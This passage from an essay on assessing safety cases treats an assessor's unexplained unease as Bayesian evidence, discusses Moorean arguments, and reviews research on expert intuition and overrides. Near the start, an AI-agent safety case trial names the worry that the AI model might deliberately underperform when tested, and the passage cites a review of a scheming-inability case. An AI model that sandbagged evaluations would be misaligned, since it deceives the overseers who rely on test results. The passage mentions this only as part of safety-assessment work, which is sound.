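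For RobotCorp, each member of the team took one of the four subjects of a Personal Understanding Statement. The work forced them to admit gaps in their understanding even though they had helped to build the case. Their registers included these entries:

| What the member did not fully grasp | Degree of grasp | Does the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The internal architecture of the AI model | Its role only | No |
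| The claimed performance of the oversight controls | Its role only | Yes |
| The derivation of the 1-in-10,000 target in the top claim | Not at all | Yes |

The entry about the target is the most telling. The team acknowledged in its own list of defeaters that the case never derives that number, so the member had no explanation to follow. Admitting that you don't understand something can therefore uncover a fault in the case.

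The trial provides much less evidence about the rule for unease. It contains no worked example in which unexplained unease leads to a search that produces a result. Three of the four members recorded some unease. The member who examined the safety argument saw five controls that each closed a different gap, with nothing obviously missing, and wrote that "The total completeness here makes me wary in and of itself". This is close to the crossing assessor's unease before the search, but the member recorded no search or outcome there. The member who examined the system gave specific reasons for concern, such as the possibility that the AI model would deliberately underperform when tested, and explained why the case could tolerate them. Another feared that RobotCorp would face an endless series of similar decisions if no evaluation could settle whether the agent was safe, also without recording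 an outcome. Under the heading for pathological coherence, the team wrote only "None identified".

Nobody took the tests of understanding either. The team designed them and set pass marks for many, but did not find out whether they are practical or can distinguish someone who understands a case from someone who has only read it. In the scenario based on the book, the team ran out of time before producing a Personal Understanding Statement. The trials show that people can fill in most of the documents and learn something by doing so, but provide no evidence that an assessor who uses the method makes better decisions.

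### When time runs out

Suppose the crossing assessor had asked for the working papers and found that three teams had searched for hazards independently, each by a different method. Suppose the other prompts had also turned up nothing, the railway wanted an answer by Friday, and the assessor was still uneasy. This is likely to happen, since reviewers often run out of time even for doubts they can state. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that when they went back to the doubts they had noted at the start of their review, they found a few significant ones that they might have developed further with more time.

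The August 2026 proposal lets the assessor send the case back for revision, accept a gap on the strength of someone else's understanding, or withhold the decision. The final verdict on the assessor's understanding can be "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient". But Barrett and colleagues do not say which response or verdict fits unease that persists when the assessor has found no reason for it. They set no limit on the search for a reason and no standard for its thoroughness, and they leave the assessor to judge whether their own unease remains.

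The two readings of the rule lead to opposite results. If lasting unease becomes a defeater without a reason, the top claim loses its support and the assessor cannot accept the case, so any assessor who stays uneasy long enough has a veto. If a defeater needs a reason, the unease no longer counts on Friday and the assessor has to sign. Neither result is attractive, and a verdict of "sufficient subject to reservations" would only record the problem, since the crossing would still open.

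At the least, the assessor can record that the unease remains, which parts of the case it concerns, what the search covered and what evidence would have settled it. The decision is then openly a holistic judgment. Withholding approval can also endanger people. If a keeper now lowers the barriers by hand and sometimes forgets, every month of delay leaves drivers at risk. Whether the unease should change the decision depends on how often such unease reflects a real fault, and on how much worse it would be to open a dangerous crossing than to delay a safe one.

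## Can it be rational to reject an argument in which no flaw has been found?

An assessor who accepts every step of a safety case and still refuses to sign looks inconsistent. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when someone may reject an argument that is "flawless as far as one can tell", and when doing so is dogmatic. For safety cases, the answer depends largely on the probability of a missed flaw. People can check an argument carefully and still miss one, so an assessor has some reason to doubt even a case that has passed review. It is harder to judge whether that doubt is large enough to justify holding up the crossing.

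### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors have worked out how probable the catastrophe is if their argument is sound. A reader who wants to know how probable it is, full stop, must also allow for a mistake in the argument. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then:

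P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the level-crossing company calculates that its controller will wrongly raise the barriers at a rate of one in a billion per hour. The assessor sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, and thinks the rate would then be one in ten thousand per hour. (These figures, like all those for the crossing below, are illustrative.) The overall rate is:

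(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

This is about a hundred times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. It is an average of two possibilities. The company is almost certainly right that the barriers will rise wrongly less than once in 100,000 years, but there is a small chance that they will rise wrongly about every fourteen months.

The chance that an argument contains a flaw can reasonably be put at one in a thousand or higher. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. In the hospital studies they cite, staff got the dose wrong 1–2% of the time,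 even though patients' lives could depend on it. These figures are only a rough guide to safety cases, which have different authors and reviewers.

To estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If these are adequate, adequate and correct respectively (T, M and C), the argument is sound, and:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

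Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. The near miss at Norwich Road was, on this division, a failure of the model. The theory that wheels connect the rails electrically was right, but contamination made the contact worse than the controller's calculation assumed.

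The safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, shows both the strength of this reasoning and its main weakness. Some people feared that the collider could produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used an argument of about thirty steps to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far greater than the calculated risk.

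The argument did have a flaw. It relied on similar natural collisions not having destroyed the planets and stars around us, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the overall risk estimate depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails.

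The rate given a flaw is also the hardest quantity to estimate. At the crossing, if it were one in a million per hour, the overall rate would be only double the company's claim. If it were one in a hundred, the overall rate would be ten thousand times the claim. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. They argue that the LHC's defenders needed the value to be very low and had given no reason to think it was. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

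A developer can reduce the risk from an undetected flaw by adding an independent argument. The LHC's safety analysis argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that did not evaporate would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that observed stars would not have survived if stable, neutral black holes were dangerous. If one argument fails, the next still covers some of the cases it was meant to rule out. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of that analysis, spoke in a talk of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No number of arguments justifies a figure that low, because the chance that somebody has made a mistake is vastly greater.

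No argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a further argument, which could also be flawed. So an assessor has to add an allowance for undiscovered flaws to the limit that Bloomfield and Rushby derive from recorded residual doubts. This allowance matters most when the claimed risk is very small, since almost any error will then have made the risk look too low. If the company claimed a 10% chance of failure, a small chance of a flaw would hardly change the figure.

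Some critics worry that such reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping it would do so, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends taking warnings more seriously as the stakes rise, discusses a related objection called "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gets their way by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous harm. At a level crossing, the mechanism for harm is obvious and the chances are not tiny.

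### Unease as evidence

A general allowance for mistakes applies to every safety case, so it gives the assessor no reason to stop this crossing and approve the next. The assessor's unease about this crossing might be a reason to stop it, if such unease is more common when something is wrong.

A whole safety case offers more opportunities for error than one calculation. Suppose, then, that 2% of the level-crossing cases that pass review hide a serious flaw. Suppose also that the assessor feels uneasy about 40% of the flawed cases and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 cases that have passed review:

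| | Seriously flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor uneasy | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| Assessor not uneasy | 12 | 931 | 943 |

Of the 57 cases that make the assessor uneasy, 8 are flawed, so the unease raises the chance of a serious flaw from 2% to about 14%. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The assessor doesn't need to know where the unease comes from, just as a driver can take a warning light seriously without knowing how the sensor works. Only 12 of the other 943 cases, or 1.3%, are flawed, so an assessor who feels no unease should become slightly more confident.

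A 14% chance of a flaw still means that the crossing is probably fine. Whether to sign also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that holding the case, which means withholding approval while people investigate further, costs 1 unit, and that accepting a flawed system costs 20. If holding always prevents the harm, the assessor should hold whenever:

chance of a flaw × 20 > 1

The threshold is therefore 5%, and the uneasy assessor should hold. Over the 1,000 cases, holding the 57 that make the assessor uneasy causes 57 units of loss and prevents 160 units of harm. Six out of every seven holds will prove unnecessary, so the assessor will often look foolish despite following the right policy.

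The conclusion changes if the assessor worries too easily. An assessor who is uneasy with 30% of sound cases, and still with 40% of flawed ones, will hold 302 cases to catch the same 8 flaws. Each held case then has a less than 3% chance of being flawed, so the assessor should accept the system despite the unease. With these costs, unease is worth acting on only if the assessor feels it with fewer than about 15% of sound cases.

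The extra investigation during a hold may also miss the flaw. If it finds only half of such flaws, holding prevents half as much harm, and the threshold for holding doubles to 10%. The uneasy assessor's 14% is still above that, but not by much.

The same method applies to the assessor who must answer by Friday after a search has found nothing. Barrett and colleagues don't make clear what such a search implies, but in this calculation it is evidence that the crossing is sound. Suppose the search would find the fault in 6 of the 8 flawed cases that cause unease. That would leave 2 flawed cases among the 51 that still worry the assessor, so the chance of a flaw falls to about 4% and the assessor should sign. If the search would find only half of the faults, 4 flawed cases would remain among 53, or 7.5%, and the assessor should hold off.

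Unease that remains when the search time runs out should carry some weight, but it shouldn't be an automatic veto. How much weight it deserves depends on how good the search was. It deserves more if searches usually dispel the assessor's unease about sound crossings, because fewer sound crossings are then left among the cases where unease remains and no flaw has been found.

Unexplained unease should change how likely an assessor thinks it is that the support for a claim is defective, by an amount that depends on the assessor's track record. Unlike a stated defeater, it does not remove that support.

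The assessor also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the assessor is uneasy because the train detector is a new design, and the 2% already accounts for that, the unease is not additional evidence.

### Reasoning backwards from the conclusion

G. E. Moore used a bolder version of this move against scepticism about the external world. The sceptic argues, from plausible premises, that nobody knows whether they have hands. Moore replied that he did know he had hands, so the conclusion was false. Since the conclusion followed from the premises, at least one premise had to be false too.

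Notes from the University of Glasgow give the pattern in its simplest form. The original argument is "p and q, therefore r", and the reversed one is "not r, and q, therefore not p". If either is valid, so is the other. Logic cannot settle which to accept, so people have to judge whether p or "not r" is more believable.

Almost everyone accepts one case of rejecting an argument without finding its flaw, even though doing so can feel like cheating. The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and Scarfone's *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments* quotes D. M. Armstrong's remark that we may still not have got to the bottom of Zeno's arguments. Yet nobody concludes that things stand still. We are much surer that things move than of any premise about infinitely divisible distances, so we can reasonably reject his arguments before finding the mistake.

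The level-crossing company argues that its log lists every hazard and that a safeguard controls every hazard in the log, so every hazard is under control. A critic can reverse the argument by saying that some hazard is not under control, but a safeguard controls every hazard in the log, so a hazard must be missing from the log. The reversed argument is valid, and the company can use it to decide where to look.

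The uneasy assessor isn't entitled to reverse the argument as Moore did, however, because nothing about the crossing is as certain as the existence of Moore's hands. The assessor thinks there is a 14% chance that the case hides a serious flaw, which is far from knowing that a hazard is uncontrolled. But the assessor can refuse to sign without reversing the argument, because refusing to accept a conclusion takes much less evidence than asserting its opposite. Given the costs above, signing requires more than 95% confidence that there is no such flaw, and the assessor has 86%.

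The assessor must still be consistent. If the conclusion follows deductively from the company's three claims, an assessor who gives each claim a 2% chance of being false cannot give the conclusion a 14% chance of being false, because the three doubts add up to only 6%. To doubt the conclusion that much, the assessor must trust at least one claim less than it seemed to deserve, but need not know which. If the argument is inductive, the assessor can instead accept all three claims and doubt the step from them to the conclusion.

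### A licence to dismiss unwelcome arguments?

A manager at the company could use Moore's move as easily as the assessor could. The manager might respond to a good argument that the train detector is dangerous by saying that the company's crossings are safe, so the argument must have a mistake somewhere. Philosophers have made the same complaint about Moore, and Scarfone collects several versions, including Laurence BonJour's charge that the approach is "both question-begging and dogmatic".

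In *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, Rinard presents Kelly's defence, which is that philosophers already reason this way. They often abandon an attractive general principle because of a single convincing counterexample, so they must give considerable weight to judgments about particular cases. A sceptical principle conflicts with a great many such judgments, so Kelly concludes that we should reject it.

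Rinard replies that this is sometimes the wrong way round. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after every long run of heads. These judgments about particular cases may be numerous and vivid, but a gambler who learns that each toss is equally likely to come up heads or tails should give up those judgments rather than the principle. Similarly, it seems obvious that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, until one learns that mathematicians compare infinite sets by pairing off their members. People's first impressions of what is believable can be backwards, and they find this out only by examining the premises.

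Rinard's examples make it hard to defend a general rule that confident judgments beat arguments. They are less of a problem for the crossing calculation, where unease, however vivid, is evidence of a flaw only if it is more common at flawed crossings than at sound ones. Suppose an assessor feels that a crossing with twenty years of safe operation is due for an accident. If this is the gambler's fallacy, the feeling will be just as common at sound crossings as at flawed ones, so the chance of a flaw will stay at 2%. The same is true if an assessor is uneasy whenever a case is badly written or comes from a disliked company, unless such cases are more likely to have hidden flaws. The manager's confidence would also carry no weight if the manager had felt it about every product the company ever made, including the ones that failed.

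Scarfone proposes another restriction for moral philosophy that also applies well here. A claim can begin with presumptive support, just as a court presumes a defendant innocent until the prosecution produces evidence. Once the prosecution has done so, the defence has to answer the evidence and can't just repeat the presumption. An assessor may likewise start a search because of an unexplained impression. If the company then shows that the assessor has been just as uneasy about dozens of crossings that later proved sound, the assessor has to do more than repeat the impression.

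This answers the objection in principle, but in practice an assessor doesn't know the figures of 40% and 5%. An assessor who wants to refuse can guess that false alarms are rare, while a company that wants approval can guess that they are common, and changing the rate from 5% to 30% reverses the decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* defends the use of rough probabilities because people making unavoidable choices have nothing better. That is a fair defence of estimating, but it doesn't make every estimate equally good. Records of earlier judgments and what happened to the systems should determine how far anyone trusts an assessor's unease.

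### Why stopping and proceeding differ

Bayes' theorem does not favour caution. An experienced assessor's confidence in a system can also be evidence, and could in principle justify an override to proceed. In the example, though, that confidence would have to be much stronger evidence than the unease is.

To raise the chance of a flaw from 2% to the 5% threshold, the assessor's unease has to be about 2.6 times as common at flawed crossings as at sound ones. Now suppose another case has failed review, and that half of such cases belong to seriously flawed systems. The assessor would need to lower the chance of a flaw from 50% to 5% before signing, so the assessor's feeling of confidence would have to be 19 times as common with sound systems as with flawed ones. If only a fifth of the cases that fail review concerned flawed systems, the figure would still be nearly 5. The requirements differ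 because the stakes set a low threshold for stopping, and because the review has already given the assessor a reason to worry about the second case.

Wrongly holding a sound case is also easier to correct than wrongly accepting a flawed one. The company can investigate, answer the doubt and open the crossing later, whereas people may learn of a wrong acceptance from an accident. This advantage is smaller when a hold is likely to end the project, because then nobody may find out that the system was safe.

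A hold can be particularly useful when it allows time for a test of whether the argument is flawed. No practical trial could show that the controller fails only once in a billion hours. But if the company's argument is flawed and the true rate is one in ten thousand, a trial of 30,000 hours has about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. With staff guarding the road, the company could run such a trial at ten crossings in about four months. If no failures occurred, the assessor's estimate of the failure rate would fall from a hundred times the company's figure to about six times. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing an argument's predictions against events common enough to observe. The trial would have to include the right conditions, however, because four dry summer months would provide little evidence about how the controller handles wet leaves on the rails.

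All this assumes that holding does little harm, which isn't always true. Refusing to approve a system leaves the present arrangement in place, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* is right to treat "doing nothing" as one option among others, with risks of its own. Suppose the crossing still depends on the keeper who sometimes forgets to lower the barriers. If the expected deaths during the delay raise the harm of holding from 1 to 4, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. The assessor's 14% now falls below it, so the assessor should sign despite the unease.

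If the present crossing were dangerous enough, the same reasoning could support an override to proceed. Suppose holding did 12 units of harm, which would put the threshold at 60%. The assessor should then approve a controller with a 50% chance of a serious flaw, even though its case had failed review, because keeping the old barriers would be worse. The decision would rest on a comparison of two dangers, which the assessor can write down and others can check, rather than on a feeling that the controller is good.

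The length of the delay matters as well. Even at the keeper's crossing, a week spent reading the hazard team's working papers might do very little harm, while a six-month trial could lead to deaths. The railway may also be able to reduce the danger in the meantime by posting a second keeper or closing the road at night. If either works, waiting again does little harm, and the assessor can reasonably act on a smaller doubt.

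## How accurate are experts when they depart from a structured method?

Nobody has measured how often a safety assessor's unease turns out to be right. Researchers have studied other experts for nearly a century, mostly in psychology and medicine. When they give an expert and a simple rule the same cases to predict, the rule usually does at least as well. An assessor's situation is a little different, because the assessor reads a structured argument first and then decides whether to depart from it. A smaller group of studies has looked at people who see a method's answer and may change it. In those studies, the results depend a good deal on why people make the change.

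### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would succeed on parole. For each of 3,000 offenders, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). They also left many cases undecided.

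In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies comparing these two kinds of prediction. In clinical prediction, a person considers the evidence, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure combines the evidence, so anyone who applies it gets the same answer. The procedure did at least as well as the clinicians in every study.

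In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl, describing the same analysis before its full publication, counted a study for one side only if the difference in accuracy was at least about as large as 60% correct versus 50%. They found that 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 8 favoured the clinicians and 64 showed too small a difference to count for either.

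The clinicians did worse overall than the formulas, even though in most of the studies they had all the information that went into the formula and more. In no study did the formula have more information than they did. Experience made little or no difference to their accuracy. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find particular fields in which clinicians excel, but the eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common.

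This is largely because people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave each score and built a formula that imitated that clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time. An assessor who read the level-crossing company's safety case twice, a month apart, might likewise be uneasy after one reading but not the other.

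These studies give assessors reason to distrust their unaided judgment but no reason to trust the safety case instead, because a safety case is not a formula like the ones studied. Burgess applied the same 21 facts to every prisoner and could check the results against what the prisoners did. The level-crossing company wanted a particular answer and chose what to put into its argument, and nobody can compare its case with the outcomes of hundreds of similar ones. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists what people need to build and use a good predictive formula, including confidence that they have chosen the right variables, an outcome they can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. A safety case for a new system usually lacks most of these.

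### The broken leg

Meehl allowed one kind of exception, for rare facts whose effect is clear. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would discard the formula's prediction. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include any, but a broken leg will almost certainly keep the professor from going.

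Meehl's broken-leg example works because the fact is easy to check and its consequence is plain, so two people who both hear about the leg will make the same correction. Many defeaters are like this. An engineer who discovers that every test of the train detector used clean rails has found something the argument left out, and anyone can see why it matters. Unease with no stated reason is different, because the assessor can't cite a fact for others to check. Meehl's exception doesn't support it, and it deserves weight only if the assessor has learned to respond to something real without being able to name it.

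### When intuition deserves trust

Experts do sometimes learn to judge accurately by intuition. Kahneman and Klein had spent much of their careers studying intuition, Kahneman its errors and Klein its successes among experts. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Both accepted that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the expert learned from earlier cases.

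Two conditions follow from this account. First, the environment must contain cues that reliably predict what happens next. Second, the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions when they judge whether a building is about to collapse. People who pick individual shares do not meet the first, because a share's current price would already reflect any public information that predicted its future price.

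Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a training programme. This is close to the best possible result for unexplained unease, because the nurses were right and the interviews turned their unease into reasons other people could use.

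People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease himself. His predictions kept coming true, which would have made him more confident in them.

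An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. People often feel confident because their information is consistent, even if it is weak or repetitive. This should worry an assessor who feels confident about a very uniform safety case, such as the one whose hazard log came entirely from a template. It is less of a problem for unease, which often begins when something doesn't fit. Kahneman and Klein treat the ability to notice that a situation is unusual as a sign of real expertise. But they also find that people are bad at telling their own good intuitions from their bad ones, so an assessor can't determine by introspection whether an intuition is sound.

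Expertise also tends to be uneven. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at judging signs of fraud. People who are right about one kind of question easily become confident about another, and neither they nor the people watching may notice where their skill ends.

### Can anyone learn to judge rare failures?

Assessors of very safe systems have difficulty meeting the second condition because the failures they are trying to predict hardly ever happen. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) reviewed the psychology of judgment to find out how far to rely on engineers who combine mixed evidence into one overall verdict. To become good at this, according to Strigini, an engineer needs to have seen a large and fair sample of similar problems, learned the right answers to them, and had evidence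 that bears on the answer.

Strigini imagines an expert who has judged twenty products, each time concluding that the chance of an accident over the next fifty years was below some tiny figure. None of the products has had an accident yet, but this is very weak evidence that the expert was right. If the expert was badly wrong, and each product really had a 1% chance of an accident over the period observed, all twenty would still avoid an accident 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If the expert was right, they would almost certainly all avoid one. A clean record is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the expert was right as if they were badly wrong.

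An assessor whose refusal ends a project gets no feedback. Strigini describes the same problem for an organisation that stops using a design method because it suspects that the method causes a certain defect. The organisation then collects no more data on whether it does, and the lack of data may strengthen the suspicion.

Engineers can also be wrong as a group, even about things that people can test. In a 1976 experiment, expert engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before it collapsed. Their predictions fell into two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside both groups' 95% confidence ranges. In another study, software engineers consistently believed they found more faults by testing programs than by reading them, but the experiment's records showed the opposite.

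Strigini's review treats engineers' judgment as more reliable for some tasks than for others. People are good at picking up cues that something is wrong, which helps experts find errors in a design or an analysis. They are bad at the unconscious statistics needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Their ability to detect omissions lies somewhere in between. It is hard to tell by inspection whether a list of hazards is complete, but someone who has seen many incomplete lists may recognise another.

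I think this distinction is the most useful part of the review for deciding how far to trust an assessor. The assessor of the level crossing has probably never seen anyone demonstrate that a controller has a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, and so cannot have learned to recognize one. But the same assessor may have seen dozens of hazard logs reviewed and found out within weeks which ones a second team had to correct. An assessor's unease about the quality of a safety case is therefore more believable than the same assessor's feeling about the safety of the system.

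Strigini argues that when a system has to be extremely reliable, it is more reasonable to trust an expert who says it will fall short than one who says it will succeed. An expert may well have seen projects fall short before, but experience could hardly have taught anyone to recognise a system that will be that reliable. Strigini offers no measurements for this argument about how people learn, but it is a reason to give more weight to an expert who overrides a structured argument to stop a project than to one who overrides it to proceed.

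Strigini suggests another reason to be wary of confident approval. Experts who know their verdict could decide whether people die may protect themselves from that thought by sorting hazards into those so likely that they must be removed and those so unlikely that they don't matter. They will then tend to find that the design has removed exactly the first group.

### Doctors' gut feelings

General practitioners face a problem similar to the assessor's. Nearly all the feverish children they see will get better without help, but a few have a serious infection, and early on the two groups can look the same. Sometimes a doctor examines a child, finds nothing alarming and still feels that something is wrong.

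*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a doctor's gut feeling helps predict serious infection. It used records of 3,890 children who had seen a general practitioner or community paediatrician in Flanders with a recent acute illness. At the end of each consultation, before any further tests, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the child's history and examination. The doctor separately recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. A panel that did not know these answers later determined that 21 of the children had gone to hospital with a serious infection.

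Across all the children, doctors had the feeling about 13 of the 21 who were seriously ill, which is a sensitivity of 62%. They did not have it about 97% of the others, which is the specificity. The more telling result concerns the 3,369 children whose clinical impression was reassuring, because there the feeling went against the doctor's own assessment:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
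|---|---|---|
| Doctor felt that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor did not | 4 | 3,319 |

In this group, the feeling had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 98.7%, so it was about 25 times as common with seriously ill children as with the others. This likelihood ratio is much higher than the crossing assessor's ratio of 8, which came from invented figures. When a doctor had the feeling, a child's chance of serious infection rose from about 0.2% to about 4%. If the doctors had acted on every such feeling, they might have caught two of the six cases that their assessments missed, but they would also have raised 44 false alarms.

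The result is based on six seriously ill children, and the likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82. The doctors also referred children more readily when they had the feeling, and hospital tests may then have found infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Van den Bruel and colleagues think this cannot fully explain the result, because the ratio was similar among the children with reassuring assessments, whom the doctors did not at first refer.

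They also looked for what prompted the feeling. Apart from a history of convulsions or reduced consciousness, the strongest influence was a parent's concern that this illness was different from any before. Drowsiness, abnormal breathing and the child not laughing also contributed. Together, the recorded features accounted for only about a third of the variation in whether doctors had the feeling. Experienced doctors had it less often, perhaps because they had learned to include such signs in their ordinary assessment, but their feeling was no more accurate than that of less experienced doctors.

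Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a doctor who has the feeling examine the child fully, ask someone more experienced, and tell the parents what to watch for. They do not want every such child sent to hospital. For a safety assessor, the equivalent would be to search further and get a second opinion before refusing to sign.

Later studies are less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children in England who had a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians reported a gut feeling for 20% of them, compared with 3% in Flanders. After adjustment for the child's symptoms and other factors, the feeling did not predict a return visit with a worse illness or a stay in hospital. It did predict antibiotics and referrals, so some of the children may have done well because a worried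 clinician treated them.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain part of the conflict. In Flanders, the feeling added something to the doctor's own overall conclusion, while in England it added nothing detectable to a statistical model that already included the symptoms. Both findings could be true if doctors notice important signs but give them too little weight in their formal assessment. The feeling would then correct the doctor's reasoning, and a good checklist might make the same correction.

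*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with fever, also found limited value in a sense that the child was seriously ill, particularly when it came from doctors still in training. A sense that the illness was minor did help predict that the child had no serious bacterial infection.

Results for adults fall in between. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 general practitioners in Spain about 1,487 patients. The doctors felt a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations. They felt it about 59% of the patients who were diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease within two months and about 21% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8. In the crossing example, a ratio of 2.8 would barely have been enough to justify a hold. For cancer alone, *Understanding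 the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* combined four studies and found that the odds of a diagnosis were about four times higher when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling, though the studies differed widely.

The feeling was most informative where doctors reported it least often. The patients, illnesses and definitions varied too much to prove that the feeling's rarity was the cause, but that explanation would make sense. When serious illness is rare, a doctor who feels alarmed about one patient in five will be wrong about most of them.

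### What happens when people can change the answer

Companies that sell thousands of products often use software to forecast demand for each one, then let staff adjust the forecasts. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Human judgment did better here than Meehl's comparisons would suggest, probably in part because the staff had information the software lacked, such as the date of a coming promotion.

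Large adjustments tended to improve the forecast, while small ones often made it worse. A planner who changes a forecast by half usually has a definite reason, as in Meehl's broken leg example, whereas one who changes it by 3% may only be tinkering. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve the forecast and more often moved it in the wrong direction, which suggests that people were raising forecasts towards the sales they hoped for.

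An override to proceed resembles an upward adjustment to a sales forecast in that somebody usually wants the result. The comparison is loose, because a sales planner learns the outcome within weeks and an assessor may never learn it. But it is a reason to ask whether someone who waives a requirement would have done so if nobody had been waiting for the system.

In Goodwin's experiment, reported in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), people could change statistical forecasts as they saw fit. When they had to explicitly request a change and record a reason for it, they made fewer needless changes that damaged accuracy. They were no less willing to make changes when changes were appropriate.

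The remedy is harder to apply to unease, because the reason is missing. If the nurses had needed to record a reason before anyone would listen, some of their early warnings might have been lost. Goodwin's rule therefore suits a decision to refuse better than a decision to search. Strigini also worries, without having found a study of it, that an expert asked to justify a conclusion may simply reread the evidence in its favour. Strigini would rather have the expert examine each step of the argument separately, and reports that asking people why they might be wrong somewhat reduces overconfidence.

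Two studies from criminal justice suggest that cautious overrides can make risk predictions less accurate. US federal probation officers use a scoring tool to place offenders in risk categories, but they may override the category. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, found that officers did so in about one case in ten. Nearly every override moved the offender to a higher category, and many concerned people convicted of sexual offences. The offenders' later rearrest rates fitted the original categories better than the new ones. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied a different tool in Ontario and also found that overrides mostly raised the risk level and made predictions less accurate, especially for sexual offenders.

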